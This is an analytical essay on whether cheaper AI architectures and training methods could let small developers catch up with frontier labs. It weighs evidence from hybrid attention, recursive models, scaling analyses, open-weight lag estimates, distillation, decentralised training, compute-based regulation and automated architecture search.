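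Of these designs, hybrids have come closest to the frontier. But Tan and colleagues warn that benchmark scores also depend on a model's size, training and computing time per answer, so a high score doesn't show what the attention design contributed. The leading American companies don't publish the full designs of their best models, and some of those models may be hybrids too. Hybrids save mainly on inference, so a company that wants to build another Kimi K3 still has to train a model with trillions of parameters.

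### Subquadratic's claims

Subquadratic says the computation for every step of its sparse attention, including the selection of tokens, grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Its technical report does not explain how the method works. Subquadratic's *How SSA Makes Long Context Practical* advertises a 56.2-fold speed-up in reading a million tokens.

According to the technical report, this figure comes from timing a single attention layer by itself on an H100, which took 966 milliseconds instead of about 54 seconds. A whole model gains less because it also does other work. If attention in Llama took 56 times less work, the full model would need five to six times less to read a million tokens. Below about 16,000 tokens, Subquadratic's method is no faster than ordinary attention. The comparison used FlashAttention-2, a 2023 program for running ordinary attention, although a faster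 version for the H100 came out in 2024.

The model's scores are good for a small model. It found a hidden statement in 49 of 50 texts of 12 million tokens each. It scored 85.4 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 87.5 per cent for Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet 4.6. It scored 13 per cent on a test of long office tasks in finance, compared with 18 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

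However, Subquadratic started from an existing open-weight model, which it doesn't name, replaced the attention and continued the training. Much of what the new model knows must therefore come from the original, and somebody else paid for that training, as with a teacher model in distillation. Ramirez and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not tried the same training recipe on other architectures, so they can't say how much of the result is due to their attention method.

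An outside test supports the narrower claims. TechDefused reports that the testing firm Appen also measured a 56-fold speed-up, and the article gives the same coding and retrieval scores as the company. It also repeats Subquadratic's claim that a benchmark costing $2,600 to run on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 costs $8 on its own model, a 325-fold difference. But the benchmark uses texts of about 128,000 tokens, and at that length the company's own figures show only an eightfold reduction in attention work. Most of the difference must have other causes, such as a smaller model or a comparison between Anthropic's prices and Subquadratic's costs.

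### Small models that reuse their layers

Cheaper training would do more to end the dependence on large data centres. One proposal is to run the same layers several times before giving an answer, so a small model can do more computation with each parameter. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from the company Sapient Intelligence, has two modules. The fast one updates its working state several times, then the slow one updates once using the result, and the cycle repeats. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a simpler version that uses the same parameters for both kinds of update.

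HRM and TRM both attracted attention for their results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a transformation, such as extending lines to the edge, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how the models achieved these results, drawing on an analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test. Their developers trained them on the example pairs from the test puzzles, created more pairs by altering the originals, gave each altered puzzle its own learned label, and combined the model's answers to the different versions by voting. Using the examples this way is legitimate, but each new puzzle requires more training.

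That makes these very small models expensive to use. ARC Prize put the cost at $1.48 per puzzle for HRM and $1.76 for TRM. In July 2026 its leaderboard listed GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose OpenAI model, at $0.04 per puzzle on the model's low setting. The best large models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, so a good score no longer means that a small model performs nearly as well as they do.

Sapient has since applied its method to language. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model in 46 hours on 16 H100s for about $1,500. The run used about 10^21 FLOP, and the team says the model competes with others that used 96 to 432 times as much compute. If the architecture were responsible for that entire difference, it would be close to the kind of advance that would let small developers keep up.

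The team's own experiments suggest otherwise. The team trained an ordinary transformer with the same compute, first in the standard way and then with HRM-Text's training method, in which the model learns to predict only the answers in a collection of questions and answers and can read each question in both directions. The scores below are percentages. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, and MATH has competition mathematics problems.

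| Model | Training FLOP | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 billion parameters, standard method | 10^21 | 40.6 | 48.4 | 35.4 |
| Transformer, 1 billion parameters, HRM-Text's method | 10^21 | 53.2 | 75.1 | 48.4 |
| HRM-Text, 1 billion parameters | 10^21 | 60.7 | 84.5 | 56.2 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 2.5 × 10^23 | 65.8 | 75.5 | 40.0 |

With the new training method, the ordinary transformer nearly matched Olmo 3 on GSM8K and beat it on MATH, although Olmo 3 used about 250 times as much compute. Most of the apparent reduction in compute for mathematics therefore came from the data and the training method.

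A smaller HRM, with 0.6 billion parameters and half the training compute, scored higher than the billion-parameter transformer on all six benchmarks for which both have published scores. This suggests that the architecture alone reduces the training compute needed by a factor of two or somewhat more. However, each answer takes more computation, because HRM-Text reuses its layers and does about four times as much computation per token as it would if it used them only once.

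The comparison leaves out some of the compute used to produce the training data. That data includes synthetic answers and solutions taken from the output of reasoning models, and the total of 10^21 FLOP does not cover the models that generated them. Some test questions had also leaked into the training data. Almost a third of the questions in DROP, a reading test, overlapped heavily with the training data, although the model scored nearly as well on the clean questions.

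Nobody has published a larger test. The training limit in the event defined at the start is 5,000 times HRM-Text's compute. The team leaves showing similar gains in models above a billion parameters to future work. At the same price per unit of compute, a run with a hundred times the compute would cost about $150,000, which many companies could afford. If the method keeps its advantage at that size, evidence should appear soon.

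### Pathway's cheap reasoning model

Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported in August 2026 on BDH-CQ, a model from the company Pathway. Its developers say it costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. The report is based on the paper by Engdahl and colleagues.

BDH-CQ has 150 million parameters and solves ARC puzzles without training on the test puzzles. It reads the examples one at a time and updates a running memory after each, much as linear attention does. It then places the new grid in a separate workspace and uses the memory to revise that workspace repeatedly before it outputs an answer. It keeps its intermediate steps as numbers instead of writing them out as tokens, as a standard reasoning model has to. Pathway has not published the exact update rules.

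BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or 29.5 per cent, with up to two attempts at each. Pathway calculates a cost of $0.0007 per puzzle from the time used on a rented chip. OpenAI's Luna scored 34.2 per cent at $0.04 per puzzle, which would make BDH-CQ 57 times cheaper. But OpenAI had just cut Luna's price by 80 per cent, which reduces the difference to 11 times.

Even an 11-fold advantage may be too high, because it compares Pathway's hardware cost with the price OpenAI charges its customers. Elsewhere, the same paper gives a cost of $0.00265 per puzzle for the standard setting, with the same score of 118, which would reduce the advantage to about threefold. Luna is also a general-purpose model, while Pathway trained BDH-CQ on ARC-style puzzles. Outside evaluators reproduced the score, but they co-wrote the paper and had no access to the model's parameters.

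In tests with new puzzles, the model could copy shapes and extend lines well beyond the distances in its examples, but it showed clear limits when sorting coloured bars by height. When its examples had at most four bars, it sorted five almost perfectly but solved only one of 24 puzzles with eight. Adding an example with eight bars raised its success rate on eight-bar puzzles to about half.

BDH-CQ is good evidence that a small specialised model can be very cheap to run. There is much less evidence that the design would end the dependence on large training runs. Engdahl and colleagues say that early experiments with up to 600 billion parameters follow "Transformer-like scaling laws", but give no data. If the design does scale like a transformer, the developer with the most compute would keep its usual advantage after adopting it.

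### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the problem is what language models learn to do. He has long called them a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, and gives three main reasons.

He first argues that errors accumulate. If each token has an independent probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.001, that probability is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and almost zero for 10,000. This argument is weaker now that reasoning models often do better when they write more, because they can correct earlier mistakes. Errors are neither independent nor permanent, so the formula doesn't apply.

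His second reason is that text contains too little about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. But most of what the eye sees barely changes from one moment to the next, so the byte count overstates how much a child learns from it. People born blind also learn to reason well. Still, the argument is more persuasive for robotics than for mathematics or programming.

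LeCun's third reason is that a language model does not plan by predicting the results of possible actions. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), is meant to do this. One network turns part of a video into a list of numbers that describes it, and a second network does the same for the missing part. A predictor then predicts the second description from the first. The system does not have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the movement of leaves. To plan, a robot predicts the results of many possible actions and chooses the one that brings it closest to its goal.

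The best-known test is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 with about a billion parameters. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then direct a robot arm to pick up and move objects in laboratories it had not seen. This is an impressive result from so little robot data, but V-JEPA 2 can't be compared with a frontier language model because it does not write programs or answer science questions.

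V-JEPA 2 follows LeCun's proposal to change what a model predicts, but it is still built from transformers and runs on the same matrix-multiplying chips as other transformer models.

### Learning after training ends

A model that kept learning while people used it might need less training in advance. But training a neural network on new material often damages the parameters that held older knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

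Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, presents continual learning as a main reason for replacing the transformer. In *What Comes After Transformers?*, she tells Lorica (2026) that transformers are "naturally ill-suited to dealing with time and learning from experience." She also thinks giving a model longer texts or letting it search documents is a poor substitute for real memory.

BDH-CQ does not yet show a solution. Its running memory changes as it reads the examples for a puzzle, but its parameters stay fixed, as in an ordinary language model. A transformer can also learn a task from examples in its prompt. Stronger evidence would be a model that worked for months, became much better at its job and kept its earlier abilities without another large training run, but Pathway has published nothing close to this.

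### Absorption into the transformer

Several of these ideas have succeeded as additions to the transformer rather than replacements for it. Some of the best open-weight models now use linear attention in three-quarters of their attention layers. Developers can also add it to a transformer after training. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) treats this conversion as a choice of which layers should keep full attention. There are about 50 trillion ways to choose 15 layers out of 60, so researchers look for shortcuts. One method described by Tan and colleagues first converts every layer, then restores full attention one layer at a time to see where it helps most.

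This pattern supports the view that there will never be a visible break. If a new component is useful, the largest developers can add it to their next model and keep using their existing data, software and chips. Outsiders would then see another year of steady progress, with the same companies ahead.

This view risks becoming true by definition. If people still call a model a transformer after its developers have replaced most of its attention, the name is a poor measure of how much has changed. Many small replacements could also add up to a large change in how much capability a given amount of compute produces. Matched training runs like those described earlier would show whether this has happened.

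The record is also selective. Ideas that fit into a transformer are cheap to try, so those are the ones developers test at large scale. The success of hybrids is therefore good evidence about new ways of handling long texts, but weak evidence about the kind of brain-like learning algorithm that Byrnes expects.

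## Whether cheaper AI spreads or stays with the largest owners

Ordinary gains in efficiency keep making a given level of AI cheaper to build, even if no new architecture matches frontier models on a hundredth of the compute. More developers can then build AI at that level, but the largest companies can use the same gains to build something better. How much power those companies keep depends on how much the better model is worth.

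### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of any efficiency gain, whether it comes from cheaper chips or better methods. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Between 2017 and 2021, for example, the cost of training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy fell from over $1,000 to $5. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance.

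More efficient training methods can spread an ability to smaller owners while the largest owner keeps its lead. Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points with every tenfold increase in compute. A large company trains with 10^26 FLOP and scores 60, a smaller company with 10^24 scores 40, and a university group with 10^22 scores 20. If someone publishes a method that needs a tenth of the compute for the same score, all three can gain 10 points without using more compute. After two such gains the smaller company scores 60, and after four the university group does too. By then the large company scores 100, so it still leads the smaller company by 20 points and the university group by 40.

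Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers' lead to grow in practice, because these developers increase their spending fastest and keep many of their methods secret. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. But OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4, released in 2023.

The largest owners' lead would shrink on tasks where performance beyond a certain level is no longer useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now adds almost no accuracy, and everyone else has caught up. But in a contest such as financial trading, a tiny advantage can win most of the reward.

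### The case for convergence

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that diminishing returns to compute act much like a ceiling. It compares two developers who each start with $1,000 of compute, about 10^20 FLOP. One spends the same amount every year and produces what the paper calls meek models. The other multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year.

Both benefit from chips that do 1.4 times as much work per dollar each year, and from methods that make each FLOP worth 2.8 times as much. If better methods count as extra FLOP, the meek developer's compute grows 3.92-fold a year and the other's 14-fold. Both follow the same scaling law:

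L(C) = 1.7 + 1070·C^(−0.155)

With C₀ for the starting compute, the difference in loss after t years is

1070·[(3.92^t·C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t·C₀)^(−0.155)]

Both developers start with a loss of 2.55. The difference between them grows to 0.20 after 3.3 years and then shrinks. After ten years the big spender's budget is about 340,000 times as large as the other developer's, but the difference in loss is only 0.09, and after twenty years it is 0.01. Spending could not grow for that long, since the twentieth year's training run would cost over $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. But the difference keeps shrinking even if both budgets stop growing, because better chips and methods still bring both developers closer to the same minimum loss.

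Measuring the gap as a difference instead of a ratio matters a great deal. When the difference peaks, the meek developer's removable error is about twice the other's, and after ten years it is seven times as large. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5 per cent risk of error. With these parameters, the observer would need about 13 tokens at the peak, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. The models become much harder to tell apart, but a long paragraph would still be enough.

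The model also makes several assumptions that favour small developers: everyone gets new methods at the same time, those methods help equally at every scale, and both developers train on the same fixed body of human text. However, the best-measured past gains helped large training runs most. Gundlach and colleagues also say they are uncertain what happens when a model learns from its own trials or from synthetic data, as reasoning models do. A company that trains this way isn't limited to what human text can teach, so it may not share a minimum loss with a developer that uses only human text.

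The case that cheaper AI will spread is stronger for people who only want to use it. If the price of a fixed level of performance falls ninefold a year, the slowest of Epoch AI's estimates, someone with a fixed budget can soon afford to run the best model available. But somebody else has to train that model and agree to share it. Data from 2025 fit this split between use and training. Commercial models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best commercial models. A comparison of open-weight models by size was inconclusive, and the gap between smaller and larger models may have been growing.

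### Why the answer depends on the measure

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that whether two developers with unequal compute converge in capability depends on how capability is measured. They must converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score, because both eventually approach that limit. On a measure without a limit, they generally converge only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute. That function rises by only 2 per cent between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. Most unlimited measures that people care about grow faster, so the developer with more compute stays ahead on them permanently.

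The same two models can converge on one measure and move apart on another. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Fogelson and colleagues assume that the frontier's horizon doubles every seven months from GPT-4 onwards, and that a developer with a fixed budget makes the same progress at 55 per cent of the speed. Their published constants give these results:

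| Years after GPT-4 | Time horizon, frontier | Time horizon, fixed budget | Success on one-hour tasks, frontier | Success on one-hour tasks, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | over 99.9% | 97% |

These curves are an illustration, not a forecast. Firms would eventually have little reason to pay for the frontier model to do one-hour jobs, but more reason than ever to pay for it to take on projects lasting years. The same has already happened in chess, where a program on a cheap phone can beat any human player, but one on a much larger computer can still beat the phone.

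The same distinction applies to inference compute. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of five, and a reliable checker can recognise a correct answer. Ten independent attempts will include a correct one 89 per cent of the time, and after fifty, further attempts add almost nothing. Spending more on a single problem therefore gives only a temporary advantage. But a company with a thousand times as many chips can work on a thousand times as many problems, and that advantage has no obvious limit. Fogelson and colleagues leave its economic value to later research. This advantage could keep most of the profit with the owners of large data centres even if everybody had the same model.

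### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the main way that frontier abilities reach people outside the companies that developed them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with three months in an earlier Epoch AI measurement. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the index's usual pace of 14 points a year, so the lag looks smaller when measured directly in months than when calculated from the point gap.

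Other tests give different lags. In April, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on computer attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated company network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it ran fewer tests of that kind.

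The newest comparisons also disagree about how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and the American model Amazon Ergo 177 days behind. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on a broader index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

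Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which developers can't train for. It also warns that some companies that host open-weight models run them badly, which would make the lag look longer on private tests. Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate for 2026, with longer lags for some difficult skills.

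This lag is roughly what we would expect from ordinary progress. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 should therefore have been about nine months behind GPT-5, by the earlier calculation that a hundredfold difference in compute corresponds to 17 months. It came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 2 points lower, which makes the lag about seven months. The compute estimate for GPT-5 and the scores are uncertain, but the lag can be explained without a new relation between compute and capability.

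The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 has met the compute limit in the event defined at the start, but not the score margin. Released in December 2025, it took an estimated 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total, and scored one point below Grok 4. By then Grok 4 was no longer the best model, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 7 points above DeepSeek-V3.2, more than twice the margin the event allows. Grok 4 also used far more compute than its score required, since GPT-5, released a month after it, scored higher with about an eighth as much.

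### What users of open weights still need

People who download an open-weight model still need hardware to run it. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 18 H100s. Small open-weight models are much easier to run. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on a single top gaming card matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer because developers often tune small models for benchmarks.

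Even a lag of a year may not matter much to someone whose task has a fixed difficulty, because an open-weight model that is good enough for the task can replace a better closed one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, which is surely an exaggeration. But they say GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that raised Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion.

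DeepSeek V4 Pro can be much cheaper to use than Anthropic's Opus 4.5, though the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. AISI calculates that, at advertised prices, 100 million tokens of its network test cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 71-fold difference. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference. The gap per task is probably smaller because DeepSeek's model used more tokens, or more of the expensive kind.

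The total cost of using AI can rise even as the price of any given ability falls, because people start giving AI longer jobs. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them is growing only three- to fourfold. If that continues, access will increasingly depend on owning chips or being able to outbid others for them, regardless of who holds the models' parameters.

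Users of open weights also depend on someone to train the next version. A thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need more than five months for a final training run the size of Kimi K2.5's, and the experiments before it take still more compute. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has allegedly delayed its releases because it lost access to advanced chips when the United States tightened its rules on renting them to Chinese firms.

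### Copying a larger model's answers

A developer that distils a closed model usually sees only its text output, so the distilled model learns best what the owner allows to appear in that output.

Kimi K3's performance may be an example. It does well on general benchmarks, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes weaker results in joint tests by AISI and CAISI, using 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, and the leading American models scored 76 per cent. The American models gained the most serious level of control in 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

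Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced cyberattacks, so Fable's outputs would contain few examples of them. The testers switched off such safeguards on the American models, which revealed abilities that ordinary customers can't copy. The test scores fit the accusation but are weak evidence for it, because Moonshot could have got the same scores by building the model without Fable and training it little on cyberattacks. CAISI also cautions that its estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than its estimates for other models, because it comes from a single benchmark.

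Owners can make distillation harder by detecting suspicious customers and hiding the model's intermediate reasoning. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese developers, now three to six months behind, could fall about nine months behind if these defences work and the chip restrictions continue. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation, and if they are right, the defences will have less effect. Even without these defences, each new level of ability would need a new large teacher model.

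### Training over the internet

Many small owners could pool their chips and train a model together. The main obstacle is communication, because in standard training all the chips combine their adjustments after every step. For a model with 72 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, they would exchange about 144 gigabytes each step. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would take more than three hours to send that much, and training takes many thousands of steps.

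In 2023 Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps before the sites average their changes. Later methods also compress the changes and send only the largest ones. This can cut communication by a factor of hundreds or more. However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make learning less efficient, especially with many sites.

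The largest such run with published details is probably the one that produced Covenant-72B in 2026. Participants, who could join or leave without approval, trained the 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, this took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute and a tenth of the limit in the event. This is an achievement for a group without a giant data centre, but the model was far from the frontier.

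Ordinary laptops could not have done the work either. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so each full copy of a model this size fills more than a dozen H100s. A participant who rents those chips from Amazon still depends on Amazon, but the group can survive the loss of any one supplier.

Learning by trial and error is easier to spread across separate machines, because each can attempt problems for a long time before sharing results. The start-up Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 reasoning model this way in 2025. But it started from a model Alibaba had already trained, so the project still relied on a large company for most of the compute.

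### Rules based on compute

Any rule that uses training compute to identify powerful models becomes less effective as capable models need less compute to train. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Kimi K2.5 took less compute than the threshold but scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Whether that is a failure depends on the rule's purpose. Regulators have to raise the threshold as training runs grow if they want to cover only the most capable models of the day. But to cover every model above a certain level of danger, they have to lower it as methods improve, and will eventually have to inspect universities and small companies.

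European lawmakers partly anticipated this in the AI Act, which lets the European Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as equally powerful based on other evidence, such as benchmark results or the number of users. Under the Act's preamble, compute used to generate synthetic data counts too, though the preamble doesn't mention compute used to train a teacher model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires the state's technology department to review these definitions every year from 2027. The revenue test spares small developers those duties, but it would also exempt a small group that found a much cheaper way to build a frontier model.

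Gundlach and colleagues suggest that governments may have to regulate data, algorithms or research breakthroughs instead of compute. That would be much harder to enforce, because large data centres are easier to count than ideas are to track. Fogelson and colleagues think limits on compute can still delay the spread of dangerous abilities. If a danger begins once a model reaches a fixed level of skill, they expect the delay to end eventually, as cheaper computing and better methods allow developers with small budgets to reach that level.

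A delay before dangerous abilities spread is useful if people use it to prepare. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments require large developers to test for these abilities and share the results, so that others can build defences in time. On AISI's figures, defenders now have four to seven months before an open-weight model can carry out the same kinds of computer attack as the large developers' models. The plan assumes that large developers reach each new ability first. If a small group used a new architecture to reach one before them, defenders would have no warning.

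## Who would find a new architecture and who would use it first

To overtake the largest developers, a small group would have to find a better architecture and then stay ahead after those developers learned of it. Finding one need not take much hardware. Researchers demonstrated the two best-known advances in modern AI on equipment that a university department could afford. Within about two years, organisations with much larger computers were getting the best results from both.

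### AlexNet

AlexNet is the image-recognition network that led most of the field to take up deep learning. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, trained it in 2012 in his bedroom at his parents' house. According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, training took five to six days on two graphics cards. The cards were made for video games and cost about $500 each when they came out. The run used roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which one H100 could now do in about 20 minutes.

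Entrants in the annual ImageNet contest had five guesses to name the main object in a photograph. The Toronto team's entry averaged the answers of seven networks and failed on 15.3 per cent of the images. The next best entry failed on 26.2 per cent.

AlexNet had essentially the same structure as a 1989 network that read handwritten digits, and a Swiss group had already won four image competitions with a similar network on graphics processors. The Toronto team's main contribution was to show how well such a network worked when it was large and trained on over a million images. Two graphics cards were enough to train one of the largest networks of this kind at the time, so an outsider could work at the frontier with very little money, which is no longer possible.

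Krizhevsky and colleagues published their code. They also wrote that faster processors and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results, so anyone who could buy more of both had an advantage. The three researchers soon formed a company and sold it to Google, and a Google team won the 2014 contest with a new network.

### The transformer

The transformer came from a company with enormous computing resources, but its inventors used very little of them. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues trained it on one machine with eight Nvidia chips (*Attention Is All You Need*, 2017). The smaller version took 12 hours and the larger one three and a half days.

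On a standard test of English-to-French translation, the larger transformer scored 41.8. The best earlier system scored 41.3 and used about 50 times as much training compute. This is surprisingly close to the event defined at the start, although it concerns one narrow task. Much of the difference in compute arose because the earlier system combined several networks. The best earlier single network scored 40.6 and used only about five times as much compute as the transformer.

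Google published the transformer's design and working software, so other researchers could use it almost at once. By April 2018, *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018) described an English-to-Czech model that was trained for eight days on eight graphics processors and beat the previous year's contest winner on several automatic measures. Two months later, *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reported a score of 43.2 on the English-to-French test, using 128 processors. In November, *Mesh-TensorFlow* (2018) presented a transformer with 4.9 billion parameters that was trained on 512 TPU cores and set a record on a language-modelling test. Small groups could still build good transformers, but groups with large clusters were already setting the records.

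Google did not keep the advantage to itself either. OpenAI used the transformer for GPT-2 in 2019 and for ChatGPT in 2022. Several of the inventors left Google to start their own businesses, and some later went back to large companies. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer. Nvidia hired Ashish Vaswani and the team at his start-up, Essential AI, in 2026.

### What a discovery costs now

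Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the compute behind 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He added up the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Eight of the 36 were changes to the architecture:

| Change to the architecture | Year | FLOP used in the original paper | Developed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | Industry |
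| Simpler normalisation (RMSNorm) | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 | University |
| New activation function (SwiGLU) | 2020 | 5.6 × 10^20 | Industry |
| Rotary encoding of token order | 2021 | 9.6 × 10^19 | Industry |
| Attention heads that share keys and values | 2023 | 1.9 × 10^21 | Industry |
| Rotary encoding adjusted for long texts | 2023 | 1.0 × 10^22 | Industry |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10^23 | Industry |
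| DeepSeek's compressed keys and values | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 | Industry |

Barnett found that the compute used to test innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding those that needed almost none. The compute that a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments roughly doubled annually. Frontier training compute grew faster, about fivefold a year. A group that wants to make a discovery therefore needs more money every year, but that money is a shrinking fraction of what the leading companies spend.

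Barnett calculates that researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with only the compute used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s. Renting eight H100s for a year costs about $140,000 at $2 an hour each, roughly what HRM-Text paid. However, the half that needed less compute is mostly older work. Each of the eight innovations from 2024 took at least 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly 70 times the transformer's total. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP, or about a month on a thousand H100s.

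These figures show what researchers used, which may be much more than they needed. DeepSeek had large clusters and could test its ideas on large models, while a poorer group might have found the same ideas with smaller experiments. But the totals leave out failed experiments and most of the later work showing that an innovation still helped at larger scale. That later work is especially important for a new architecture because gains in small models often disappear at scale. A small group might find the right idea for $100,000 but need at least several million dollars to prove it.

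Universities produced only seven of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list. He warns that companies tend to cite their own work, and the list covers only methods that fitted into a transformer, so it probably understates what outsiders could contribute to a very different design.

### AI systems that search for architectures

Language models can now propose architectures, write the code and run the tests, which may let small groups try far more ideas. The best-known example is ASI-Arch, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*. The system searched for improvements to DeltaNet, a form of linear attention. In each round, a language model used summaries of earlier experiments and relevant research to propose and code a new design. Other parts of the system trained the design, fixed errors in the code and analysed the result for the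 next round.

The system ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as improvements on the best existing designs. They then trained five at 1.3 billion parameters. The best scored an average of 0.97 points above DeltaNet across 14 tests, while Mamba-2, the strongest human design in the comparison, scored 0.34 above. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $40,000 at the price above, not counting the language models that ran it.

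A gain of one percentage point in a small model falls far short of a hundredfold saving in compute. The five finalists also trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42 to 99 per cent more memory, so some of their advantage would disappear if training times were equal. They improved on DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the tests that had guided the search, but by only 0.29 on new tests, which suggests that the search partly fitted its designs to the tests it used.

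The designs were not very original, and the best ones mostly recombined familiar components. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify where the ideas in the best 105 designs came from. It traced 49 per cent to published research and 45 per cent to the system's own earlier experiments, and classed only 7 per cent as original.

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) tried to widen the search by giving each of 16 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a background in a different scientific field. Over 80 rounds, the agents developed a design that adds a second, simpler memory to an existing form of linear attention. At 1.3 billion parameters and equal training compute, the new design beat the original in every category of test. Without the different backgrounds, the search stopped improving early.

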